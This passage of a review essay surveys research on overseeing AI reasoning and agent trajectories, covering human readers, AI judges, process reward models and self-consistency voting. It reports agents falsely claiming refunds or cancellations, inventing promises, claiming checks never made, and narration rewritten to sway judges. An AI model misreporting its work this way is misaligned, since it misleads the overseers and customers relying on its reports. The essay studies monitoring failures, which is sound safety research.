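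Missing steps can be an especially serious problem for people who oversee agents. The refund agent that never called a refund tool wrote nothing false until its last line, so a reader could have caught the mistake earlier only by remembering that the agent should have called the tool.

Confident wording made readers less likely to report errors. Park and colleagues reworded the reasoning with terms such as "definitely" or with hedges such as "possibly". Readers reported errors in 40.5% of the confident versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones. These averages appear to include reasoning without errors, so part of the drop could reflect fewer false alarms, but the effect was strongest when the reasoning was missing steps. Tone barely affected agreement or trust.

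Ratings were lower mainly among readers who noticed the planted errors. Readers who missed an error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the ratings for reasoning with no planted error. Readers who noticed one gave 3.30 and 1.99. This doesn't prove that noticing the error lowered their trust, because people who already disagreed with the verdict may have read more critically.

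Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with contradictions that ChatGPT produced by itself. In one explanation, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions evidently helped people reject wrong answers, but the comparison rests on only three contradictory explanations, so the difference may partly reflect the particular questions.

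All 12 explanations for right answers were consistent, as were nine of the 12 for wrong answers, so consistency had a likelihood ratio of 1.33 in favor of a right answer in this small collection. This ratio isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because ChatGPT wrote every explanation to specification.

Models had similar difficulty with missing steps. Park and colleagues gave the same reasoning to six models that can read both images and text, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models identified 70% to 94% of the contradictions, depending on the model, but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. When the researchers repeated the test five times on a smaller set, the model checker caught the contradictions every time but missed 58% of the omissions in all five attempts.

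The instructions strongly affected how many omissions a model found. It found 31% when given a general request to find errors and 79% when the request described the types of error, with a false alarm rate of 20% in both cases. A request that focused on omissions raised detection to 90%, but the false alarm rate rose to 50%. More specific instructions might help people too, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

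### Overseers of agents

Most of these participants were lay readers who spent a minute or two on a single answer. An agent's overseer may know the work better and may be able to open the files, but usually has far more to read. Someone who knows the subject can check an answer without relying on the explanation. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw only the AI's answer and said they knew the solution judged 80.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who couldn't solve the problem, though these groups were small.

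The experiments also made the AI wrong half the time, and participants had little reason to expect it to be reliable. A working agent may succeed on most tasks, which can make people check less. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about this. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less is often a sensible way to save time, and several interviewees said they still checked important work. But others realised only after something went wrong that they had stopped checking.

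*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of people supervising an agent that used a web browser. Participants in the first study worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents, so inexperience can't fully explain their mistakes.

In that study, people could watch the agent, read its steps, look at screenshots and take over the browser. They still got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In another task, a participant asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, although the cart in the browser, which they could have checked, showed only two.

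The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that set out the requirements of the task. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A reasonable search can still stop before it reaches the page with the answer, and a flowchart makes the steps the agent took easier to see than the page it missed.

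For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations). Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations), but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85 standard deviations). The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that a clearer record can reassure people more without improving their decisions.

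People can run an agent's work and still miss its defects. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the project's checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that didn't. People readily noticed the defects that caused visible failures, but they often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident.

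Some of these participants ran generic checks that couldn't expose the defect, much as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' training experiment had done, and some saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

In practice, many overseers don't read the whole record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* had to diagnose long reasoning traces. Some began with the plan, others with key assumptions or results. Many found the traces too long and repetitive to follow, and some turned to outside sources, such as a web search. Two overseers who both call a trajectory coherent may therefore have read different parts of it.

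### Arguments for and against, and debate

If a one-sided explanation leads readers to accept more wrong answers, showing them the other side may help. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a model wrote up to 250 words on why an answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. People who read both accepted the fewest wrong answers. They accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, so the criticism did not simply make them more suspicious overall.

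Palod and colleagues conclude that the two-sided arguments were the only condition that "genuinely improves" people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the evidence is weaker than that. People judged 60.4% of answers correctly with the two-sided arguments, and did equally well with the trace. The main statistical model found a significant improvement over the answer alone (p = .032), but that was one of 15 tests. A simpler comparison put the improvement at 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, so there may be no improvement.

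When the answer was wrong, people did significantly better with two-sided arguments than with a one-sided argument (p = .017). The differences between two-sided arguments and the trace (p = .139) and between two-sided arguments and the answer alone (p = .156) could be due to chance.

Even if the measured rates are exactly right, the practical benefit is modest. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and readers accept its answers at the rates in the experiment:

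| Shown with the answer | Right answers rejected, out of 90 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 10 | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.6 | 5.4 | 9.1% |
| The full reasoning trace | 22.5 | 5.4 | 7.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 29.1 | 4.7 | 7.1% |

Someone who accepted every answer unread would have an error rate of 10%. Reading the two-sided arguments would lower this to 7.1%, but the reader would also reject almost a third of the correct answers. Real readers would probably reject fewer answers if they knew the AI was usually right, and they would then accept more of the wrong ones.

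The quality of the opposing argument also matters. In the paper's example, the AI had correctly solved an integral using a symmetry rule. The argument against the answer contained only warnings that someone might misapply the rule or make an error in the next step. A reader who can't do the mathematics may struggle to tell such warnings from a real objection.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and respond to each other, and a person or another model decides. Palod and colleagues' experiment wasn't a debate, because a single model wrote both sides and neither side answered the other. Rebuttals might be particularly useful for pointing out missing steps, which readers seldom notice by themselves. If one debater points out that the agent never called a refund tool, the overseer can easily check this in the trajectory.

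Debaters who see only the trajectory can't supply evidence missing from it, and a debater rewarded for winning may learn to persuade instead of inform.

Kim and colleagues tried a much simpler form of challenge in a preliminary study with 16 people. After answering questions with ChatGPT's help, participants tried again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as one asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right, and in two of those ChatGPT had changed its own answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

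Sources were more useful. Across both attempts, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT based its answer on the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first and noticed the mistake only after checking the sources.

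## Experiments on AI judges that read reasoning and trajectories

An AI judge can read every line of a long trace but usually sees nothing else, so its performance roughly indicates how much a thorough reader can learn from the trace alone.

Coherence is hard to use as a test because almost everything passes. In a pilot for their study of AI judges, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked six people to assess 18 AI-written solutions to difficult physics questions, including whether each was coherent. Of the 103 coherence ratings, 92.2% were identical, and the researchers dropped the question because the ratings carried almost no information. If the usual rating was "coherent" and these solutions were right as often as those in the main study (65%), a solution rated coherent had at most a 70.5% chance (65 ÷ 92.2) of being right.

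*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) found much the same when it analyzed models' traces. Logical coherence appeared in almost every trace, whether or not the answer was right, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Verification, where the model checks its own work, did correlate with correctness. An overseer might therefore do better to look for checks than for coherence, although a model can also claim a check it never made, like the "careful examination" in the Putnam solution.

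### Eight judges and 237 physics solutions

In their main study, Yeadon and colleagues asked judges to find errors instead of rating coherence. They used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set written to be hard for the best models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps. The researchers planted no errors, so every mistake was one that a strong model had made.

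Each solution then needed two labels: whether the final answer was right, and which step, if any, first contained a false statement. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two AI models debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In total, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) also reports that right answers often come with invalid traces, particularly on harder problems.

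Eight models judged the solutions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written a third of them. At first the judges saw only the question and the solution. In the table, a faulty solution is one with any false step. The last column shows how many times more likely the judge was to accept a sound solution than a faulty one.

| Judge | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
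|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 62.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 26.4% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 45.7% | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 3.6 |
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 3.5 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash had the best recall, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Its ratio of 2.8 is based on just 13 acceptances. Acceptance by most of the other judges provided very little reassurance.

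Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did much better, and its flags were more informative than its acceptances. About 55% of all the solutions were sound, compared with about 81% of those Fable 5 accepted. Of the solutions it flagged, about 94% were faulty, compared with 45% overall. Arcuschin and colleagues also found traces more useful for rejecting answers than for certifying them.

Judges were considerably worse at locating the error. On average, they flagged a faulty solution and named the right step in only 26.1% of cases. Some of that reflects real ambiguity, since even when the physicists and the AI debate both found an error, they named the same step only 51.4% of the time.

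### Giving the judge the right answer

Tests of AI judges often give the judge a trusted answer, so Yeadon and colleagues measured how this affects the judge's accuracy. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty solutions a judge flags and the share of sound ones it accepts. A judge that guesses, or that gives every solution the same verdict, scores 0.5. The eight judges averaged 0.637 without an answer, 0.712 with an answer described as unverified, and 0.796 with an answer certified as correct.

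Most of this improvement came from the 83 solutions with wrong answers. When the judges had a certified answer, they caught about 95% of these, up 29.9 percentage points. Even Qwen3-32B, which had been barely better than chance, caught 96.2%, close to Fable 5's 98.8%.

On the 24 solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, the judges' average recall fell from about 52% to 44% with the certified answer. The 95% confidence interval for the change is −19.6 to +3.0 points, so the certified answer may not have hurt recall, but there's no sign that it helped. The prompt had warned the judges that a correct answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

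A program that read none of the reasoning and simply flagged every solution whose final answer differed from the certified one could have done better than the average judge. It would have caught all 83 wrong answers, missed all 24 flawed arguments and never flagged a sound solution, for a balanced accuracy of (83/107 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.888.

An overseer who only wants to know whether the answer is right does not need the judge in that case. The judge is useful when no trusted answer exists or when how the agent reached its answer matters. The higher score is misleading about how well the judge would do in either situation.

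Most of the 24 flawed arguments had only minor errors, however. In eight, the error was in an idea that the model was only exploring or later repaired. Seven had a false side remark, and seven had a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't change the conclusion. Only two reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. In one of these, part of the question was whether a mute on the bridge raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. The model answered that the frequency goes down because the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the mute's extra mass does lower the frequency.

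A judge that misses an error that was later corrected has not misled anyone about the outcome. The study also has too few serious cases to show how well judges catch arguments that fail completely but still reach the right answer.

### When the certified answer is wrong

Solutions with right answers may differ from those with wrong answers in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment with seven of the judges, in which they kept the solution the same and changed only the certificate.

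For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the researchers told judges that the solution's answer was certified correct. Judges flagged a share of these solutions that was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a judge working without an answer had already found the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong. Judges went on to accept the solution in two of these cases when the true answer was certified, and in 98 when the wrong answer was.

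For 50 sound solutions, the researchers certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The judge's flag rate rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the new cases, the judge blamed a particular step in the reasoning rather than only reporting that the answers disagreed, although every step was sound according to the reference labels.

These verdicts therefore partly measured whether the solution's conclusion matched an answer that the judge took to be true. That isn't unreasonable, since a reliable answer key is good evidence about whether a solution contains a mistake. But the judge reports its verdict as a finding about the reasoning. If it reports that step 7 misapplies a conservation law, an overseer can't tell whether it found the error by checking the reasoning or looked for one because the answers didn't match.

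Certified answers can also be wrong when nobody has planted an error. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 questions closely and judged the official answer to be wrong or physically unsound in 16. For agents, the nearest thing to a certified answer may be a status message from another system. If a judge reviewing the kettle refund were told to treat the payment system's "refund issued" message as reliable, it would probably approve the trajectory, and might explain at length why each step was right.

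### Planted faults in an agent's work

Experts take a long time to label natural errors, and they still disagree. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoided this problem by using a simulated customer-support desk in which the location of every fault is known. A written procedure tells the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm the order is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and include only claims that the tool results support in the final reply. A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 clean trajectories. Another program then changed one step of a clean run and reran the rest, so that the tool results matched the altered actions.

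This gave 300 faulty trajectories, 50 with each of these faults:

- looking up the order a second time instead of reading the policy
- reading the policy for a product that doesn't exist
- issuing a refund without checking eligibility
- refunding an unauthorised amount
- stopping before the job is done
- adding an invented promise to the final reply

The first four types of fault leave the final reply the same as in the clean run. A judge that sees only the customer's request and the reply gets identical text for both runs, so it can't tell them apart. In the experiment, such a judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it would have flagged the clean versions just as often.

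Recall alone hides this, so Mohammadi compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

The judge that read only the reply flagged 25 of the 50 runs with an invented promise, a recall of 50%. It also flagged the clean originals of 17 of those runs, or 34%. Its paired discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is 0.50 − 0.34, or +0.16. A perfect judge would score +1, and one whose flags had nothing to do with the fault would score 0. Most of the judge's apparent success therefore came from a tendency to flag these replies even without the invented promise.

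Mohammadi tested two small models, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, along with a program that applied eight fixed rules.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules, no AI | 66.7% | 0% | +0.60 |
| 14B model, reads only the reply | 61.3% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14B model, checks each step | 85.7% | 0% | +0.83 |
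| 14B model, majority of three step checks | 84.3% | 1% | +0.81 |
| 8B model, checks each step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |

(The last column isn't simply the difference between the other two, because some clean runs gave rise to more faulty versions than others, and not every original was in the judged set.)

The 8B model had the highest recall, but it flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories, including every clean one. Its explanations named the step with the planted fault in 222 of its 297 correct detections. The model evidently had some ability to locate faults but couldn't usefully judge whether a run contained one, at least with this prompt.

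How often the reply-only judge flagged a run depended on the kind of request. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full refunds but none of 50 escalations for expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. Its recall for each fault therefore depended on which requests the fault appeared in. Mohammadi repeated the test two months later on a newer version of the software that runs the model. The judge's recall on the four invisible faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, and its paired discrimination was zero both times.

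In practice, a flag from this judge would also be weak evidence of a fault. If 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, only 9% of the runs it flagged would be. The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs in its test, so at the observed rates every run it flagged would be faulty. But with so few clean runs, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, in which case 55% of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

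### What an instruction to check each step buys

The two 14B judges differed in both what they saw and what they had to do. Mohammadi separated these by running all four combinations. For the four faults that don't change the reply, paired discrimination came out as follows:

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Sees every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

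The judge had to see the agent's steps to catch these faults, and its instructions accounted for the remaining difference in detection. When it saw the steps but was told to judge the reply, it still flagged every refund where the agent had skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount. It flagged faults that cost nobody any money much less often, catching 32 of 50 runs where the agent looked up a nonexistent product and 6 of 50 where the agent never read the policy.

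The judge scored perfectly at detecting skipped steps, whereas people and models often missed omissions in the experiments by Park and colleagues. This is probably because the judge had the desk's procedure in its prompt and could compare the trajectory with a list of required steps, while a reader of free-form reasoning has to work out what should be there. Some of the planted faults were also easier to catch than real ones. In 75 of the runs, the agent refunded the full order total but the reply gave the authorised amount, so a judge that saw the steps could also notice the mismatch.

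The instruction did not make the judge check the final reply. When it could see the agent's steps, the judge caught only 18% of the invented promises, and nearly all of those were the same sentence, an apology that offered a voucher. It flagged that sentence every time, but it flagged the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run the reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and accepted the run with 92% confidence. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence and still accepted it. Advani also found that AI judges struggle with false claims of success. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that rewriting an agent's narration without changing its actions can change an AI judge's verdict.

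Using the majority of three verdicts took three times as long and gave no measurable improvement. The majority missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three verdicts had flagged the run.

Asking for a separate verdict on every step can also make judges less accurate. In one version of the physics experiment, Yeadon and colleagues showed judges a solution one step at a time and counted it as flagged if the judge objected to any step. Average balanced accuracy was 0.614, slightly below the 0.637 for judges that saw the whole solution at once. One reason is that every step is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of sound ten-step solutions. These judges also couldn't see how the solution turned out, and neither can a monitor that has to stop an agent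 before it acts.

### Planted faults and a real agent's faults

Planted faults come with exact labels and a clean version for comparison, which natural faults lack, but the researcher chooses the mix of fault types. Mohammadi planted equal numbers of six types, four of them invisible in the reply, so the gap between the judge that sees only the reply and the one that checks the steps depends heavily on that choice.

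Qwen2.5-14B itself worked the support desk in 60 runs. The rules and a check of the outcome labeled 13 of them faulty, all because the model stopped too early. These labels could not detect invented promises or use of the wrong tool, so other runs may also have been faulty.

On these runs, the step-checking judge lost much of its advantage. It flagged 6 of the 13 faulty runs and 4 of the 47 sound ones, while the reply-only judge flagged 11 and 18. The step-checking judge was therefore 1.7 times as likely to accept a sound run as a faulty one, compared with 4.0 times for the reply-only judge. Its flags were still more informative than the reply-only judge's. With only 13 faulty runs, and the same model acting as both agent and judge, these results can't establish which judge is better in general, but they are a clear reason not to assume that the perfect scores on planted faults will carry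 over.

In all seven failures that the step-checking judge accepted, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that read like a resolution of the case. Mohammadi's 50 planted early stops ended instead with a holding message, which a reader could recognise as unfinished, and the judge caught 44 of them. A fault that a program inserts into a good run tends to leave a noticeable inconsistency, whereas when a model goes wrong by itself, the rest of the trajectory usually follows coherently from the mistake.

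### Models that score every step

A process reward model is a judge trained to score each step of a solution separately. Developers use these scores to train other models, choose the best of several solutions, and steer a model as it generates text. In principle, a smooth overall argument should mislead a process reward model less easily, because the model has to score every step.

Process reward models often give high scores to wrong steps that look plausible. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen-PRM-7B, a leading open model of this type. It approved 95.4% of correct steps and 69.3% of incorrect ones, so it was only about 1.4 times as likely to approve a correct step as an incorrect one.

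They trace the bias partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled mathematics solutions, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one bad step spoils a solution even if the others are fine. A model that approved every step would therefore be right 73.1% of the time, and the usual training method, which scores each step separately, does little to discourage this.

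The bias sets a limit on what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose a model produces many solutions to a problem, a judge approves or rejects each one, and the developer picks at random from those it approved. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct and α the share of incorrect ones that the judge approves, and suppose it approves every correct one. However many solutions there are, the chance of picking a correct one approaches:

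p ÷ (p + (1 − p)α)

If p is 0.7, the limit is 77% when α is 0.69 and 83% when α is 0.47. Generating more solutions can't raise the limit, because the number of convincing wrong solutions grows in proportion to the number of right ones.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that wrongly rejecting good work matters much less than approving bad work, since it only delays the search. Their proof assumes that the judge never approves bad work. If it sometimes does, the limit depends on the ratio between its approval rates for good and bad work. A judge that approves 47% of bad solutions and only half of the good ones would have a limit of 71%, barely above the starting point.

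Their remedy, called PRISM, trains the model on pairs of possible next steps for the same partial solution, teaching it to score the correct step above the incorrect one. This cut the approval of incorrect steps from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the approval of correct ones fell from 95.4% to 87.3%. The likelihood ratio rose from about 1.4 to 1.9, but nearly half of the incorrect steps still passed. A small model trained with PRISM's scores solved 42.5% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 31.2% for one trained with the original scores, though it did slightly worse on two harder sets of problems.

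Human labels supplied about 26,000 training pairs, and the researchers expanded these to roughly 220,000 by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as wrong for the current position. For example, writing down the root of a quadratic equation before doing the algebra counts as a wrong step even if the root is correct. These pairs teach a model to notice when a step doesn't follow from the steps before it, which is closer to coherence than to truth. It's encouraging that this helped on a test of incorrect steps, but the model may have become better at spotting gaps than at spotting false statements that appear where a step of that kind belongs.

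*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to plant faults in correct mathematics solutions, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a subtly altered fact, to test whether models could detect them. The best of 25 models scored 68.8 on a combined measure, against 83.8 for people. Open process reward models averaged 58.1 on contradictions and 54.4 on missing conditions, while people scored 85.0 and 81.6. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but their difficulty with contradictions is striking, because a contradiction is the one fault that a judge could find by testing for coherence alone.

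### Stronger judges and stronger authors

*How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (Algaba and colleagues, 2026), as described by Yeadon and colleagues, tested how well AI readers could predict whether an answer was correct from different amounts of information. The extra value of seeing a reasoning summary or the full trace varied substantially with the reader's strength and with whether the reader could also see the question.

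Yeadon and colleagues point out that a reader who can see that a question is hard may guess that the answer is wrong without learning anything from the reasoning. They avoid this problem when they compare verdicts on the same solution under different conditions.

In the physics experiment, Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844 without any reference answer, while the two weakest judges scored about 0.53. Every judge had the same instruction to find the first false step, so the instruction alone barely helped the weaker ones. On the support desk, the instruction made a 14B model nearly perfect at detecting broken procedure. It probably helped more there because checking an agent against a written procedure takes less knowledge than checking a physics derivation.

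Companies that use small judges to save money also have to consider which model wrote the trace. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models increasingly long openings of a stronger model's trace and tested whether they could finish the problem. If a trace sets out its working in full, the small models should start to succeed well before the end, but if it skips steps that only a strong model can fill in, they should struggle.

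Across 12 models and about 84,000 traces, more accurate models tended to write traces that helped small models less, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so capable models don't have to be hard to follow. Helpfulness also gave some indication of how well weak judges could verify a model's traces in mathematics and logic, but it was a poorer guide when verification depended on knowing facts.

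Replacing a small judge with a frontier one solves only part of the problem. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the best judges in the physics experiment when they worked without an answer, flagging 83.3% and 84.1% of the solutions with wrong answers. When a false certificate endorsed those answers, they flagged only 19.2% and 26.8%. Every other judge in that comparison flagged a larger share than either of these when there was no certificate.

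## Sampling studies: agreement across a model's repeated answers

An overseer who has no trusted answer can ask the model the same question again and see whether the answer changes. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method for problems with a definite final answer. They showed a model some worked examples and sampled many solutions to the same problem. The solutions differed because, in sampling, the model picks each word partly at random. They then took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning.

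In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. When Google's PaLM always chose its most likely next word, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different steps. Taking the most common answer from 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy on grade-school problems like this from 56.5% to 74.4%.

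Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher when more of the samples agreed, and suggested using the share of samples that agree, the model's self-consistency, as an estimate of its confidence. Developers have since used this estimate to decide which answers to accept, which questions to pass to another model and which to leave unanswered.

### The assumption that errors scatter

Voting finds the answer that the model is most likely to give, which may not be the right one. It helps only if the model's mistakes are more varied than its correct answers. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that they are, because faulty solutions are less likely to reach the same answer. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and splits the other 60% evenly among six wrong answers, the right answer will win almost any large vote. But if the whole 60% goes to one wrong answer, a vote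 among three samples is right only 35% of the time, and larger votes do even worse.

The samples aren't independent in the sense the theory of witness reports requires, even though they don't copy each other. Someone who knows the right answer may still not know which mistake the model tends to make on this question, so seeing the first sample helps them predict the second.

### High agreement on wrong answers

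Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right*, tested self-consistency as a confidence score with 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Using 50 samples per question, Ding examined whether the most common answer was more likely to be right when a larger share of the samples gave it.

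The rank correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59 across the 12 comparisons. It was higher on AIME, where two wrong answers are unlikely to match by chance, than on GPQA. The table gives the GPQA results. Its last column shows how many times more likely high agreement was when the most common answer was right than when it was wrong.

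| Model | Right overall | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Likelihood ratio of high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason in steps | 58% | 59% | 28% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 1.2 |

The full GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, but agreement among them was the least informative about whether they were right. Its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all questions and on 48% of those with high agreement. Ding found a similar pattern in a small check of three Claude models. Opus 4.7 was the most self-consistent, but Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate, and high agreement among Sonnet's answers was a better sign of a right answer.

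The samples came from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts, so an error that recurs across many of them is probably not caused by the wording of a particular prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried it. But the students didn't record which release of each model they used, and they may have shared code, so Ding reran 48 questions with known releases. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (89% against 82% on average), although both models got 48% of the questions right. A few of the recurring errors may be faults in the test, since some questions seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong official answer.

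Some of the agreement did not depend on the content of the answers. Models can favour certain positions in a list of options, so Ding shuffled the options twice for 48 questions. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though these drops are uncertain with so few questions. Mini's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. A model could therefore give the same letter 50 times without having a settled view of the science.

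Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* to estimate how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a stable preference for one wrong answer to a given question. They simulated a model that had these preferences but drew each sample independently. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. On GPQA, at least, drawing more samples would mostly have measured the same preference more precisely.

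Agreement was more useful for saving money. Stopping once the answers converged took 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50 and did not increase errors.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Ding's study left out reasoning models, which might be expected to make fewer repeated mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace using identical weights. This avoided the differences in size and training that would complicate a comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. Althoubi tested models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of problems and drew eight samples per problem.

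Althoubi's measure, the collision index, is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then:

collision index = sum over wrong answers of nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

Suppose five of the eight samples are wrong, with four giving 140 and one giving 90. The index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) ÷ (5 × 4) = 12/20, or 0.6. It would be 1 if all five matched and 0 if all five differed. The calculation leaves out correct samples, so the index shows how concentrated the errors are without depending directly on how many there are.

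Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons:

| Problems | 8B model, reasoning off → on | 32B model, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

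If reasoning had no effect, the chance of ten rises out of ten would be 1 in 1,024, although the comparisons aren't fully independent. Position bias can't easily explain the result, because each model saw the same options in both modes. A more serious worry is that the models made fewer errors in reasoning mode, so the average for that mode came from a different and probably harder set of problems. When Althoubi kept only the problems on which a model made at least two errors in each mode, the index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

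Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. Althoubi puts a problem in the "danger zone" if fewer than half of its samples are correct, because one wrong answer can then be repeated often enough to win the vote. On average, 36.9% of problems were in the danger zone without reasoning and 13.6% with it. An overseer of the reasoning model would therefore see fewer wrong answers, but would catch a smaller share of them by repeating the question.

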